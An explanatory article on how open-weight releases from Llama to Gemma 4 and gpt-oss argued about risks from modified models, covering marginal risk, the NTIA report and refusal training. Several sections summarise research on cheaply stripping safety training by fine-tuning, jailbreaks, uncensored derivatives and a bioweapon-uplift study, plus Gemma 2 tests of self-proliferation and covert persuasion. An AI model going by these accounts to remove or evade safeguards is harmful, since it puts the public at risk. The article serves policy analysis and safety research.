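# How major open-weight releases argued about modified-model risk, from Llama to gpt-oss

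## What a developer can and cannot know when it releases model weights

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, including by retraining it. Meta, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published open-weight language models since 2023, some of them close in ability to the best models that companies keep private. The developer can neither see the versions other people make nor recall them. Developers therefore tend to publish reasons and evidence that a release is acceptable. That argument is hard to make because it has to cover those later versions as well as the model the developer built and tested.

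### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal training

A language model calculates an output from an input using learned numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The resulting weights hold what the model has learned and are stored as a file. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of about 65 gigabytes, which fits on a single data-centre processor. Training it took 2.1 million processor-hours, but copying the file takes only a decent internet connection.

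Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not the training data or training code, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. So these models are usually not "open source", though many people call them that.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data or rewards. It costs a small fraction of the original training, which is much of the appeal of open weights. A hospital can adapt a model to medical notes, or a university can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. A derivative is any model made by modifying a released one, by any method.

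After its initial training, a model will continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one, so developers also use fine-tuning to teach it to decline harmful requests. This refusal training changes the same weights as any other training, and later training can change them again. The knowledge behind a refused answer can remain in the model. A small number of harmful examples is enough to undo safety training, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI. Users can also weaken safety training by accident when they fine-tune on ordinary data.

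### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers send it requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer can use separate programs to block dangerous questions or answers. It can also keep records and look for patterns of abuse. It can patch faults for everyone at once, and if a patch fails, it can switch the model off.

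A developer that hosts its models can cut off access to them after release. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, because of what Anthropic understood to be a way around one model's safeguards. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was removing both models for all users. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic began to restore them in July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

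No one could carry out such an order for a downloaded model. Users can run it without the filters. The developer never receives their requests, so it cannot monitor them, and a patched version helps only those who choose to install it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI withdrew a faulty update of its hosted GPT-4o in April 2025 but cannot do the same with gpt-oss.

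A website such as Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, can delete a file, which deters casual users but does not remove copies under other names or on other sites. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, uploaded between January 2024 and March 2026, from which someone had deliberately removed the safety behaviour. Other users had repackaged them in 8,164 compressed versions that run on ordinary hardware. One account with 936 of those versions has since disappeared from the site.

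A developer can learn something about what happens to its weights after release. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models through public download counts, which totaled more than 3 billion, and traced derivatives through a tag that names the parent model. Much of the modification is routine. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributed 21% of Hugging Face downloads to models derived by supervised fine-tuning. But download counts do not show what anyone did with the files, and derivatives that are never uploaded do not appear in these records.

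Safeguards on hosted models can fail too, so the contrast with open models is less sharp than it looks. Users find jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and Anthropic wrote in the same statement that it suspects no provider can currently prevent them all. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of hosted models, which can weaken refusals. Developers of open models, meanwhile, may be able to monitor some use, because many people run these models on rented servers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues noted in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that developers could arrange some monitoring with the firms that rent out the servers. The lasting difference is that the developer of a hosted model has a chance to learn of a failure and can then respond.

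Before releasing a model's weights, the developer knows more about the model than anyone else. It has the training data and all the internal test results, and it can attack and retrain the model as much as it likes. But it cannot know who will download the weights, what private data they will use, or what new training methods and tools people will be able to apply to those weights two years later.

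### Four ways to change a released model

The simplest change is to remove the model's refusals. A model that refuses to write an email impersonating a bank will write it after anti-refusal training. Developers call the result a helpful-only model. The training adds no new knowledge to the model.

Users can also add a dangerous skill the model never had. A general image model cannot draw a particular private person, but users have fine-tuned open image models to produce sexual images of specific people. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents with real victims. The user added the skill that causes the harm, so testing the original model for it would have found nothing.

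A developer may have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss with material on hazardous biology. A downloader who has the missing material, such as a collection of virology papers, can train the model on it and restore some of what the filter removed. This is harder than removing refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that filtering can withstand hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training. Filtering may also reduce some of the model's useful abilities.

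The last change is to the software around the model and leaves the weights alone. A user runs the model without the screening program that its developer recommends and connects it to a search engine. The model can then retrieve the virology paper that was left out of its training data, and as Tse and colleagues observe, data filtering does nothing to stop it from using what it retrieves. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse the web and run code, and warned in the model card that some businesses would have to add safeguards to match those in OpenAI's hosted products.

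A safety test can easily cover one of these changes and miss the rest. If a developer strips out the refusals and repeats its tests, it measures the capabilities the model already has. That is useful, but it doesn't show what a downloader could add through further training. Similarly, a filtered model that scores badly when tested without a browser may do much better with one.

### Absolute and marginal risk

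Even a developer with a fair idea of what modified versions could do needs a standard for how much risk is too much, and two are in use. Absolute risk is the harm a model could enable, judged against a fixed threshold, such as whether it would let a person without training make a biological weapon. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A related term, uplift, means how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other available means, such as the internet.

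The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. A model may exceed the fixed threshold yet add almost no risk if an equally dangerous model has already been free to download for six months.

Kapoor and 24 co-authors gave the fullest early account of the marginal standard in February 2024. Most worked at universities and non-profit groups, though a few worked at Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations with a stake in open models. They drew on threat modelling in computer security to propose six steps for assessing each kind of misuse, then applied them to two cases, automated searches for software vulnerabilities and the creation of sexual images of real people without their consent.

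1. Identify the threat. The analyst states what the misuse is, how it would happen, and who would do it with what resources. Hackers, small groups and states might all search for vulnerabilities. Fake sexual images come mostly from individuals and online groups.
2. Establish the existing risk, without open models. Attackers have long had free automated tools for finding weak points in software. Image abuse also has a history: Photoshop came first, then face-swapping programs, and one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.
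3. Establish the existing defences. Software companies run the same search tools on their own products and pay outsiders who report flaws. Social media platforms can take images down, but the software that makes them runs on home computers.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with an open model. For images the evidence was plentiful, since fine-tuned open models had put the abuse within reach of people with no editing skill.
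5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Language models can help defenders search for flaws too. Image models already run on telephones, so nobody can stop their spread, although action against models tailored for abuse, and against the distribution of images, remains feasible.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The vulnerability analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and that better models will not shift the balance dramatically. The image analysis assumes that people will go on misusing the models already released, however safe later ones are.

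They concluded that open models posed a low marginal risk in the first case and a considerable one in the second. The vulnerability finding is specific to the time it was made, because it rests on an assumption about future models that has to be checked again with each new generation.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that these studies might be sound, but did not on their own show that open models had increased the risk. If nobody has completed the analysis, nobody has shown that the marginal risk is low either, so much depends on whether developers must show that it is low or critics must show that it isn't. A developer keen to publish will find it convenient to leave the burden of proof with critics.

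The framework has three limits that its authors acknowledge. It offers no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, or against the downsides of withholding one. It covers only known kinds of misuse. It can show that a model developer and, for example, a social media platform need to act together, but it cannot make them do so.

Another objection is that the baseline for marginal risk moves. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) recorded a high-level consensus in favour of judging openness by marginal risk. The 2026 edition adds a warning that small increases can accumulate over successive releases. Hypothetically, if every release were 5% more dangerous than the best model already available, and each passed because 5% is not much, the fifteenth would be about twice as dangerous as the starting point, though no single decision would have permitted an increase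 that large.

### What the NTIA concluded in 2024

The US government took up the marginal standard in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had called for the report, and the NTIA received 332 public comments, including one from Google.

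NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. Open-weight models had to pose more of that risk than comparable closed models. Large general models had to pose more of it than smaller models or other technology, such as search engines. And future releases had to add to the risk from open models already in circulation. NTIA also cautioned that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to distribute another.

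On this test, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It judged that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It therefore advised against restricting open weights for the time being, and recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, and act if the risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits. The evidence would come from research, tests before release, and audits (compulsory if necessary). Closed models would provide early warning, since open models tend to reach the same abilities later, after an interval NTIA called the "policymaking runway".

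An appendix sketches how a threshold might depend on how much training a person would need to build a weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to obtain. If a master's degree were enough and the materials could be bought from a specialist supplier without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the weights or the materials.

The agency acknowledged two weaknesses in the plan. The plan covered only models with roughly 10 billion parameters or more, but the image models behind much of the documented abuse are far smaller. The second weakness is more serious for any argument about release, because researchers mostly study models that are already out and might find proof that a model was too dangerous to release only after its release.

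### Five questions for a release argument

Much of what a developer can usefully offer is therefore evidence gathered before the release. Five questions help in judging how much that evidence can support.

The published version of a model, with its refusals intact, is the easiest to test, but testing it shows the least about modified versions. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists tests for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining, among its priorities.

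What a test can show about modified-model risk depends on the attacker it assumes. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tricks; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams; and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. Showing that ordinary users cannot modify a model is not enough, because one capable team can do the work and upload the result for everybody else. A failed attack shows that particular methods failed within a particular budget, but it does not prove that the model is safe.

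A test score supports a release decision only if the developer can name the score at which it would have withheld the weights, and preferably named it before running the test. The threshold should arguably be stricter for open weights than for a hosted model, where filters and monitoring reduce some of the risk.

The same release can look harmless or worrying depending on whether the developer compares the result with the internet, closed models or other open models.

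The developer has an interest in what its tests find, and before release it also decides who else may examine the weights. Other outsiders can download the model and repeat the tests only after release.

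## Llama and Llama 2 in 2023: refusal training and its cheap removal

### The first LLaMA: selected researchers, then everyone

Meta first tried to limit misuse by choosing who received the weights. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence allowed only noncommercial research, and the company would approve applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories case by case, to "prevent misuse". Meta described easier fine-tuning as an advantage of smaller models. The models had no refusal training, so control over access was the main safeguard.

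Meta's restrictions on access to LLaMA lasted a week. On 3 March, a torrent of the model (a file-sharing link that lets users copy data directly from one another) appeared on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement printed in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness.

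Meta also tried to get copies of the model taken down. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a code-sharing site, accusing a project of hosting the model or helping people download it. GitHub applied the notice to the project and all its copies, 403 repositories in total, but this did not affect the torrent.

On 6 June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They accepted that open models help researchers find and fix faults and can stop a few large firms from dominating the field. But they complained that Meta should have known the weights would spread, yet "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment". They noted that LLaMA would write a message in which the sender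 pretends to be someone's son who is in trouble and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused to write one.

The letter contained nine questions, with answers due by 15 June. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whom it had consulted about the risk. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an interface it controlled, and whether it had a policy on which models were too capable to publish.

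The senators said little about modification. They mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and soon withdrew, partly because it gave false answers. They also asked what Meta had done to track the "repurposing" of its model. They did not ask whether Meta had tested what LLaMA could do after hostile fine-tuning.

VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science. It also quoted experts who saw the letter as an attack on open-source AI.

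### Meta's case for releasing Llama 2

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 to the general public, dropping case-by-case approval. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) allowed people to use, modify and distribute the models, and businesses could now use them too.

The release included two models, each in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). Llama 2, the base model, had been through only the initial training on text. Meta had fine-tuned the other, Llama 2-Chat, to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. The paper *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described both models and gave Meta's reasons for publishing them.

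Some of the safeguards depended on the user's cooperation, so they helped companies that wanted to behave well, but someone planning a fraud could ignore them. An acceptable use policy prohibited illegal and harmful uses. A Responsible Use Guide advised developers on building safe products, and sample code showed them how to screen the model's inputs and outputs.

The refusal training was more substantial, and Meta did it in three stages:

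1. Trained annotators wrote risky requests together with safe answers, and the model learned to imitate the answers. A few thousand examples were enough for this stage.
2. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour, compared several of the model's answers and picked the safest. Meta trained a separate model to predict their choices, then used its scores to train the chat model further. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback.
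3. Meta put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of risky prompts, collected the improved answers, and trained the model to give such answers without the instruction.

Meta then had more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and misinformation, attack the model with prompts for several months, a practice known as red teaming. Each tester initially found an average of 1.8 prompts an hour that made the 7B model misbehave, and this fell to 0.45 after several rounds of attack and retraining. Some testers looked at nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues called their findings "marginal" and wrote that Meta had mitigated them, but gave no scores to support that judgement.

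In the final safety evaluation, human raters judged answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts. Llama 2-Chat broke the safety rules about as often as, or less often than, the other chat models tested, including ChatGPT. Meta warned that the content standards probably favoured its own model. It also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back because it lacked the time to red-team it sufficiently. Meta therefore treated red teaming as a condition of release, but it did not say what test results would lead it to withhold a model.

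All of this evidence concerns an attacker who prompts the chat model as Meta released it. Meta compared the model's behaviour with that of other chat models, but did not estimate how much Llama 2 would help a criminal who already had a search engine.

Finally, Touvron and colleagues argued that openness itself improves safety. "Collaboration will make these models better and safer," they wrote, because researchers, civil society and policymakers could examine the models and work on solutions. They added that open release would spread expertise, spare other companies the cost of training, and let small businesses compete. The research benefit is real, and even critics of the release acknowledged it. But the same access lets others retrain the model for harm, and the paper gave no evidence on which effect would be larger.

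### The base models and the unfiltered training data

Meta applied refusal training to the Llama 2 chat models but not to the base models. The base models' training data excluded some sites with a lot of personal information about private individuals, but otherwise "no additional filtering was conducted".

Touvron and colleagues gave three reasons for not filtering Llama 2's pretraining data aggressively. A model that has seen hate speech is better at detecting it, and aggressive filters can accidentally remove text about some demographic groups. They also found that models trained on less filtered data needed fewer examples to learn safe behaviour later. They therefore said that developers should deploy the base models only after "significant safety tuning". On a standard test, 24.6% of the 70B base model's outputs were toxic, against 0.01% for the chat version.

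This leaves a gap in the release argument, because anyone who wanted a Llama 2 without refusals could train the base model to follow instructions using examples that contained no refusals. Meta also did not describe any attempt to keep material on weapons or hacking out of the training data, so the released weights included whatever the models had learned about those subjects.

### Did refusal training remove any abilities?

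Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that people might use the models for misinformation, bioterrorism or cybercrime. They wrote that they had tuned the models to avoid such topics and "diminish any capabilities they might have offered for those use cases".

Meta's safety evaluation could not show whether training had removed the model's ability to help with a topic or only taught it to decline, because the raters would count both a refusal and an ignorant answer as safe. If someone stripped out the refusals, a model that had only learned to decline would give good answers again, while one that had lost the ability would still give poor ones.

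In *BadLlama*, outside researchers Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) soon ran the missing test by retraining the 13B chat model for less than $200. The original refused 99.03% of 520 harmful instructions in a public test set, and the altered version refused 2.11%. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", so a useless answer would have counted as compliance. They also found the test set repetitive and lacking in many kinds of misuse, such as biological weapons, so they created a second set of 783 prompts and hired three people to judge the answers without knowing which model had produced them. In most categories of misuse, the altered model followed 99.5% of the instructions. A single evaluator rated its answers, on average, between moderately and very helpful. The altered model's scores on most general ability tests fell slightly.

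In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did the same to the largest model, also for under $200 and with a single processor. Refusals on the 783 prompts fell from 744 (95%) to 5 (0.6%). The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63.

These three authors also worked on BadLlama, so the two studies are not independent. But Lermen and colleagues report that another team could undo the safety training of both Llama-2-Chat and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) summarised that team's work for policymakers.

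The new training probably supplied little of the harmful knowledge itself. When Lermen and colleagues used a simple jailbreak on the original chat models, without changing any weights, refusals dropped to between 35% and 55%. Their altered 70B model also became more willing to answer requests about copyright, which its new training data did not cover. Gade and colleagues repeated an example from Meta's paper, a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early version of Llama 2-Chat had written the email, and the finished version had refused. Their altered model wrote one again, in the name of an invented bank director.

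The 2023 studies did not establish whether a model stripped of its refusals could give accurate help with weapons. General tests such as MMLU measure little of the relevant knowledge, and a willing answer can still be wrong. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* later tested this more directly, using multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry and Llama 3 models of five sizes, from 1 to 405 billion parameters. The larger models scored higher, and removing their safeguards did not lower their scores but sharply increased their compliance with dangerous requests. A model can also still recognize harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning has weakened its refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a request's harmfulness could still be read from the model's internal representations.

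The evidence therefore counts strongly against Meta's word "diminish", at least for modified models. Refusal training mostly changed whether Llama 2-Chat would use an ability, rather than whether it had one. That distinction hardly matters to someone typing into the unmodified model, but it is decisive for a release of weights, because people who download them can remove the refusal training.

### The price of removal and the charge against Meta

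Gade and colleagues put the computing cost of training the original 13B model at about $553,000, more than 2,700 times what they spent removing its refusals. Removing refusals soon cost even less. *Badllama 3*, a follow-up from July 2024, put the cost at less than $0.50 for Llama 3 8B and less than $2.50 for the 70B version.

Most users did not need to pay even that, because "uncensored" versions of the 7B model were online within two days of Llama 2's release (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*). Gade and colleagues found that a popular 13B derivative of this kind refused 13.26% of the harmful instructions in the public test set. It was less compliant than their own private model, but anyone could download it.

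Lermen and colleagues objected that Meta's paper described its safety training and red teaming in detail but did not discuss hostile fine-tuning. The criticism seems fair. Touvron and colleagues treated further training by other people as a way to make the models safer or more useful. When they told users of the base models to be particularly cautious, they assumed those users meant well.

Lermen and colleagues described the misuse risk from models of the time, such as Llama 2, as limited, but expected later ones to be much more capable in areas such as hacking and biology. They called on developers to assess the risks of fine-tuning before publishing weights. Gade and colleagues wanted the assessment to go beyond refusals. They expected that training a model specifically for deception or harassment would make it considerably better at those tasks, though they did not try it.

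### Would a web search have done as well?

The obvious reply is that a model that repeats public information adds little to what a search engine already provides. This argument about marginal risk was hardest to defend in biology.

Gopal and colleagues, most of them at MIT or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asked 17 people to pose as bioterrorists who were open about their aims and find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because existing immunity makes it unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today. The participants ranged from novices to graduate students in biology and had one to three hours. They could search the web and question two versions of Llama 2 70B. One was Meta's chat model, which the researchers confusingly called "Base". The other was a derivative without refusals that had cost about $200 to make, which the researchers trained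 further on virology papers.

Meta's version almost always refused, while the derivative nearly always tried to help, and all but one of the participants found the derivative much more useful. None of them obtained a complete plan, though one came very close. The derivative also invented references and facts, which wasted a lot of their time. The extra training on virology papers made no appreciable difference to its accuracy or abilities.

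When participants missed a piece of information, the researchers asked the altered model for it themselves, and the model could always supply it. But unlike a novice, the researchers already knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer. They acknowledged that a person with enough technical skill could piece together several routes from online sources and scientific papers. No participants worked with a search engine alone, so the study could not show how much the model added. Meta ran human trials with that kind of comparison for Llama 3.1 the following year.

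Gopal and colleagues answered that they had never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. In their view, a model saves a novice from reading many difficult sources, explains what they mean, and quickly shows whether an idea is feasible. People use chatbots for things they could look up because it is easier, and Gopal and colleagues expected this ease to affect what people attempt. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure it. They also made a stronger claim, that current models had arguably not reached the point where open release does more harm than good, but later ones would. This forecast assumed that safeguards could be removed, which was well established by then, and that models' biological ability would grow, which was an extrapolation.

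They also argued that under the EU's draft AI Act, liability for a catastrophe would probably fall on the unknown person who had altered and shared the model. They wanted the law to hold the original developer liable for damage above a set threshold, whoever caused it, and to make developers insure against it. Insurers would charge less for a model that outside evaluators had found to lack dangerous abilities, which would give developers a reason to pay for the evaluations.

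## Gemma from 2024 to 2026: weighing a release that cannot be undone

Google released its first open-weight Gemma models on 21 February 2024, seven months after Llama 2. They came in two sizes, 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, both small enough to run on a laptop or desktop computer. Google published each size as a base model and as an instruction-tuned model, trained further to hold conversations and avoid harmful answers. It kept its most capable models, the Gemini family, on its own servers. Unlike Meta, Google discussed hostile fine-tuning from the start.

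### The argument for the first Gemma

In the technical report *Gemma* (2024), Google admitted that it "cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent", although its terms of use prohibited this. It also acknowledged that it could not put filters around a downloaded model and that the release was irreversible. Its case for going ahead anyway has three premises and a conclusion:

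1. People already have access to larger systems than Gemma.
2. Releasing Gemma will therefore have a "negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio".
3. Gemma will be useful for research, auditing and building products.
4. The benefits of releasing it therefore outweigh the risks.

This is an argument about marginal risk. It suits open weights better than Meta's reliance on refusal training did, because it can hold even if every safeguard fails. A criminal who can already download a stronger model and strip out its refusals gains little by doing the same to Gemma.

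Google did not say which larger systems it meant. The comparison is fair if it meant larger open models such as Llama 2 70B, which anyone could also retrain, but poor if it meant larger hosted models, whose developers can filter requests and cut off users. Size is also only a rough guide to ability. Gemma 7B scored 64.3% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 54.8%.

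Google treated the irreversibility of an open release as a reason for general caution, not as a premise in its argument. It noted that the harms from open models were not yet well defined and had no established method of evaluation. As capabilities grew, it might test for longer, stagger releases or offer other kinds of access. But because Google could not recall the weights to correct a mistake, it should have wanted stronger evidence for Gemma than for a hosted model of the same ability. The report does not explain how much stronger.

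### The internal review and the fine-tuned tests

On the day it released Gemma, Google wrote in *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), a post on its open-source blog, that it would release a model only if it expected significant benefits and judged the danger of misuse to be small or manageable. It had held Gemma to a higher standard than its proprietary models because developers have fewer ways to limit the harm from an open model.

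Five weeks later, Google told the NTIA's inquiry into open weights that the benefits of a release had to "significantly outweigh" the risks (*Response to Request for Comment*, 2024). Under this rule, large enough benefits could justify releasing a model with a serious risk that nobody can mitigate, which the earlier rule would have blocked however useful the model was. Google used the later rule again in its reports on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. It has not explained how its reviewers weigh benefits such as better language tools for 15 Indian languages, which outside developers had built from Gemma, against a small chance of helping someone make a weapon.

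The most important evidence about modified versions of Gemma is also in the NTIA comment, where Google wrote that it had tested the models for dangerous capabilities in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cybersecurity; and autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other machines and keep itself running. For these tests, Google fine-tuned a base model to be as inclined as possible towards undesirable actions, in order to find an "upper bound" and measure how close the model came to a dangerous capability. Google reported no results of concern. By Google's account, the first Gemma was an exception to OpenAI's later criticism that earlier open releases had been tested only in their released version.

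Google published almost no details of the exercise, leaving out the scores, the score that would have raised concern, the fine-tuning data and the budget. Its description suggests that the fine-tuning was closer to anti-refusal training than to teaching the model virology.

The technical report instead gave scores for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, all from instruction-tuned models. Google also had people compare Gemma's answers to about 400 safety prompts with those of Mistral 7B, a rival open model. They preferred the 7B Gemma's answers 63.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Outsiders could repeat many of the published tests, but they had to take Google's word for its tests of hostile fine-tuning.

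### Google's objections to its own argument

In the same comment, Google raised several good objections to the kind of argument it had just used. It warned that size is an imperfect measure of risk, since a small specialised model may be more dangerous in its field than a large general one. Some abilities are discovered only after wide use, so developers might release a model "under a false premise of limited marginal risk". Several releases could also add up to an increase in risk that no single developer had considered.

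Google added that a model's abilities can change substantially within a year as people find better prompts, connect it to other software or fine-tune it. It cited research in which most such improvements raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. This matters for an irreversible release because the developer has to judge the weights once, while other people can keep improving them.

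Google responded to these problems by recommending more caution with stronger models. It expected some future models to be dangerous enough to justify a strong presumption against releasing their weights. Developers might have to offer their most capable models through a hosted interface for an extended period without a major safety incident before releasing the weights. Google also wanted governments and civil society to help set the thresholds, rather than leaving this to the laboratories.

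Google argued that liability for misuse should usually fall on whoever is closest to the final use, since the original developer cannot check what people do with open weights. Gopal and colleagues had wanted the law to hold the original developer liable for the largest harms. Google's proposal makes sense when a company builds a careless product on Gemma, but it offers little protection against an anonymous person who retrains the model at home.

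### Gemma 2: scores for the published model

Google was much more open about dangerous capabilities in *Gemma 2* (2024), its report on models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. It tested instruction-tuned models and gave most results for the largest. In the hacking exercises, the model had to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. The self-proliferation tasks included setting up a language model on a rented server. In the persuasion tests, volunteers thought they were talking to an ordinary chatbot, but it had secret instructions to get them to do something.

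| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro (hosted) |
|---|---|---|
| Public hacking exercises solved | 34 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Google's own hacking exercises solved | 1 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Harder hacking exercises, based on Hack the Box | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Self-proliferation tasks completed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Steps completed within those tasks | 22 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Volunteers persuaded to click a suspicious link | 34% | 36% |
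| Volunteers persuaded to run unexplained code | 11% | 17% |

Gemma 2 could not complete even the easiest self-proliferation task, installing a Bitcoin wallet. But Gemma models had improved quickly at hacking since the previous generation, when the coding model CodeGemma 7B solved only 12 of the 76 public exercises. On three of four tests of spotting vulnerabilities in code, Gemma 2 did little better than chance. For CBRN, Google used multiple-choice questions and reported only that the models' knowledge was "low".

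These numbers allow outsiders to compare Gemma with other models, which they could not do for the first release. But they cover only the model as published. Google did not report results for a version fine-tuned to remove refusals or to hack better, and it did not mention the upper-bound method it had described to the NTIA a few months earlier. Gemma 2 might have solved more than 34 of the hacking exercises if an attacker had trained it on similar ones, and the report gives no way to estimate how many more.

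Google again predicted a negligible effect on overall risk, but this time it specified that the larger, more powerful models it had in mind were open, which made the comparison fairer. In the same report, though, it claimed a new state of the art for open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers. Only four open models in its ranking placed above Gemma 2 27B, and each had at least 70 billion parameters. The premise still held, but by a smaller margin than "negligible" suggests.

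Google also noted that it had received no reports of malicious use, and repeated this for Gemma 3 in 2025. This is weak evidence, because malicious users have no reason to report themselves to the email address Google had published, and although Google did some monitoring, it could see little private use.

### Gemma 3: relying on tests of stronger models

Google published fewer tests for Gemma 3, released in March 2025. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), it agreed that irreversible releases require rigorous risk assessment but adopted the rule of thumb that thorough tests of a stronger model often give enough assurance about weaker ones. It therefore ran a reduced set of tests on the instruction-tuned models and reserved detailed assessments for cases that seemed riskier.

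Google tested CBRN knowledge because the models had become better at science and mathematics. It again used multiple-choice questions and described the models' knowledge as low without giving scores. It published no new results for hacking, self-proliferation or persuasion, and none for a fine-tuned version. It repeated its prediction of a negligible effect.

The rule of thumb is sound if testers have removed a strong model's refusals, worked hard to bring out its abilities, and found it well short of dangerous. A weaker model of the same kind is then probably safe too. The rule does not hold if the strong model was acceptable only because its developer could filter and monitor its use. Google did not name the stronger model it had in mind, so readers cannot tell which situation applied.

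The rule also does not help once the stronger model's own results are concerning, as soon happened. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. It also showed detailed and accurate technical knowledge of CBRN subjects, which could lower some barriers for people with few resources. These results do not show that Gemma 3 was dangerous, since it was much weaker. But for later Gemma models, at least in cybersecurity, Google could no longer rely on a clean result from its best model and would have to test the Gemma models themselves.

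### Gemma 4: a stronger model and less evidence

Gemma 4, released on 2 April 2026, was far more capable than Gemma 3. Its 31-billion-parameter version scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, about twice the 42.4% scored by Gemma 3 27B. Its competitive programming rating was 2150, compared with 110 for the older model. It could also reason at length before answering and operate other software.

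Google tested Gemma 3's CBRN knowledge because the model had become better at science, and by that reasoning Gemma 4 needed the test more. But the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) contains no dangerous-capability scores and no results for a fine-tuned version. Google wrote that Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini, and that models of every size produced "minimal policy violations". The policies cover content such as hate speech, sexual material and instructions for causing harm.

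Google ran these tests without safety filters, as a downloader might run the model, but it did not report removing the refusal training. Like Meta's tests of Llama 2-Chat, they show how the published model answers, not what it could do after hostile fine-tuning. The model card that Google DeepMind published on Hugging Face adds no figures on this. Against malicious use, the card lists educational material and a way for users to report misuse. In 2024 Google told the NTIA that developers should explain publicly why an open release creates no new or marginal risk, and the Gemma 4 report does not meet that standard.

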